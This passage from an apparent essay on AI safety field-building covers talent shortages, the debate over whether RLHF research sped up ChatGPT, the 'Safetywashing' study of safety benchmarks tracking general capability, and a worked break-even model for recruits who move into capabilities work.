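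The shortage is worse outside research. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours says the field has few seasoned managers and that experienced researchers sometimes manage because nobody else can. These reports support the 2026 proposal to headhunt people in mid-career more than they support bringing in thousands of junior researchers.

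This is also the best available evidence on dilution. Organisations told MATS that they mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. MATS thinks training people who can set new agendas may be more valuable, and most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would need people who could create new approaches. Three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently, so the easiest people to hire are those who do well on somebody else's project.

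The 2025 staff count roughly shows what people in the field work on. Groups studying the theory of idealised agents, MIRI's old subject, had about eight active staff, roughly 1% of the technical total, while those listed under interpretability had about 120. The analyst put each organisation under one heading, so all the technical safety staff counted at Anthropic appear as interpretability researchers, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Whether this imbalance amounts to dilution depends on how promising the theory was. MIRI stopped treating its technical programme as a main effort without being forced to by newcomers.

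### Did safety researchers hasten the chatbot boom?

Recruits can also speed up AI without leaving safety. Hendrycks wanted safety work to advance AI capabilities as little as possible, and the usual example of work that failed to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on human preferences. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one demonstration, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. They asked a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like a backflip, and trained the robot on the answers.

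In a chatbot, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts which of two answers people will choose. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A is one point ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

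The commercial value soon became obvious. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out the same year.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* in January 2023. He argued that having people judge an AI's actions was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers had to try basic solutions before they could make progress on harder problems. He thought RLHF contributed little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but thought somebody else would have developed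 it by then. He also argued that holding it back might lead people to underestimate AI for longer, making later changes more sudden.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by the claim about profits. ChatGPT had just been a huge success, and he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy public access mattered much more. He also thought people had failed to notice how good the models already were. In his view, a version of ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

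OpenAI's comparison doesn't settle this, because the smaller model had also learned from example answers before the RLHF began. Even if Christiano is right that somebody else would have developed RLHF, the original work would still have made a difference for a year if the replacement had come a year later, and Habryka was worried about an investment race that started immediately. The safest conclusion is that safety researchers helped make a product that accelerated the industry, and nobody knows by how much.

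ChatGPT also helped the safety community in one respect. Bengio started to worry about extinction after using ChatGPT and GPT-4, which fits Christiano's point that people might otherwise have gone on underestimating AI. Some critics go further and blame the community for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders answer that anyone who blames the community for such indirect harms should also credit it with indirect benefits, including a field of researchers who had studied the problem for years before governments asked about it.

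### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Safety work can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. For each of dozens of models, they statistically combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

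Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that ranking models by score and by capability gave the same order. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better result on TruthfulQA and call it progress on safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models looked less safe.

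The choice of score can matter as much as the subject. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90%, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. The first model gets 0.09 and the second 0.24 because the first is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores tracked capability very closely, while calibration error alone tracked it only weakly.

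A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still be useful. A false medical answer can hurt someone whatever caused it, and a more capable model may give fewer of them. The correlation mainly suggests that safety recruits aren't needed for that problem, because companies will improve the score anyway. It doesn't show that working on the benchmark speeds up AI, and an uncorrelated benchmark may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Some of the same researchers released MASK in 2025, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest, so honesty looks like a problem where extra people could make a difference.

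### How many recruits can a programme afford to lose?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a programme trains 100 people who would otherwise have become doctors, and all of them end up in either safety or capabilities. If each safety worker does 1 unit of good, each capabilities worker does h units of harm, and c people go into capabilities, the programme produces 100 − c units of good and hc units of harm. The two are equal when c = 100/(1 + h). If a capabilities worker does as much harm as a safety worker does good, h is 1, and the good and harm are equal when 50 people go into capabilities.

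Few recruits would really have become doctors. If S of them would have worked on safety without the programme, and C of them on capabilities, it deserves no credit for the first group and no blame for the second. The break-even point becomes

c = (100 − S + hC) / (1 + h).

| What the 100 would have done otherwise | h = 0.2 | h = 1 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in unrelated jobs | 83 | 50 | 17 |
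| 30 in capabilities, 70 in unrelated jobs | 88 | 65 | 42 |
| 80 in safety, 20 in unrelated jobs | 17 | 10 | 3 |

The first column matches the view attributed to Richard Ngo that one safety researcher is worth five capabilities researchers. The person at MATS who gave the eight-to-one ratio guesses that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers. The last column fits the view that a few hundred people drive most AI progress and that recruits may join them.

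If 11 of the 100 went into capabilities, which is the highest of the real estimates, the programme would do more good than harm in seven of the nine cases. It would not in the other two, where most recruits would have worked on safety anyway. BlueDot's own figures are close to that row, since 85 of its 105 new safety workers had already planned such a career. The row slightly understates the programme's benefit, because it doesn't count getting someone into the field a year early.

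Other recruits fit the top row better. Neel Nanda, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, he describes how a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and several internships changed his plans. The essay also reports a 2023 survey of 329 people, most of whom worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these 329, 60% listed a programme funded by the grantmaker's team among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the team found some respondents through such programmes, and people may have been inclined to mention them to the funder asking.

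Mainstream ML researchers belong in the middle row, and for them C could be much higher than 30. If all 100 would have spent their careers on capabilities anyway, the formula gives 100 whatever h is, so they could all return to their old work without the programme having done harm, unless it had made them better at that work. This supports Ruthenis's view that moving people out of capabilities research is a gain, provided the recruits do useful safety work while they stay.

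Every case gets worse if some of the people who stay in safety contribute nothing. If half of them contribute nothing, the break-even point for would-be doctors at h = 1 falls from 50 to 33. The example also counts all recruits equally, but one who founded another OpenAI could easily matter more than the other 99.

MATS could find out which row its fellows belong in. Its mentors rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first to miss out are probably very similar, so comparing what such pairs are doing three years later would show roughly how much the programme changed the numbers working in safety and in capabilities.
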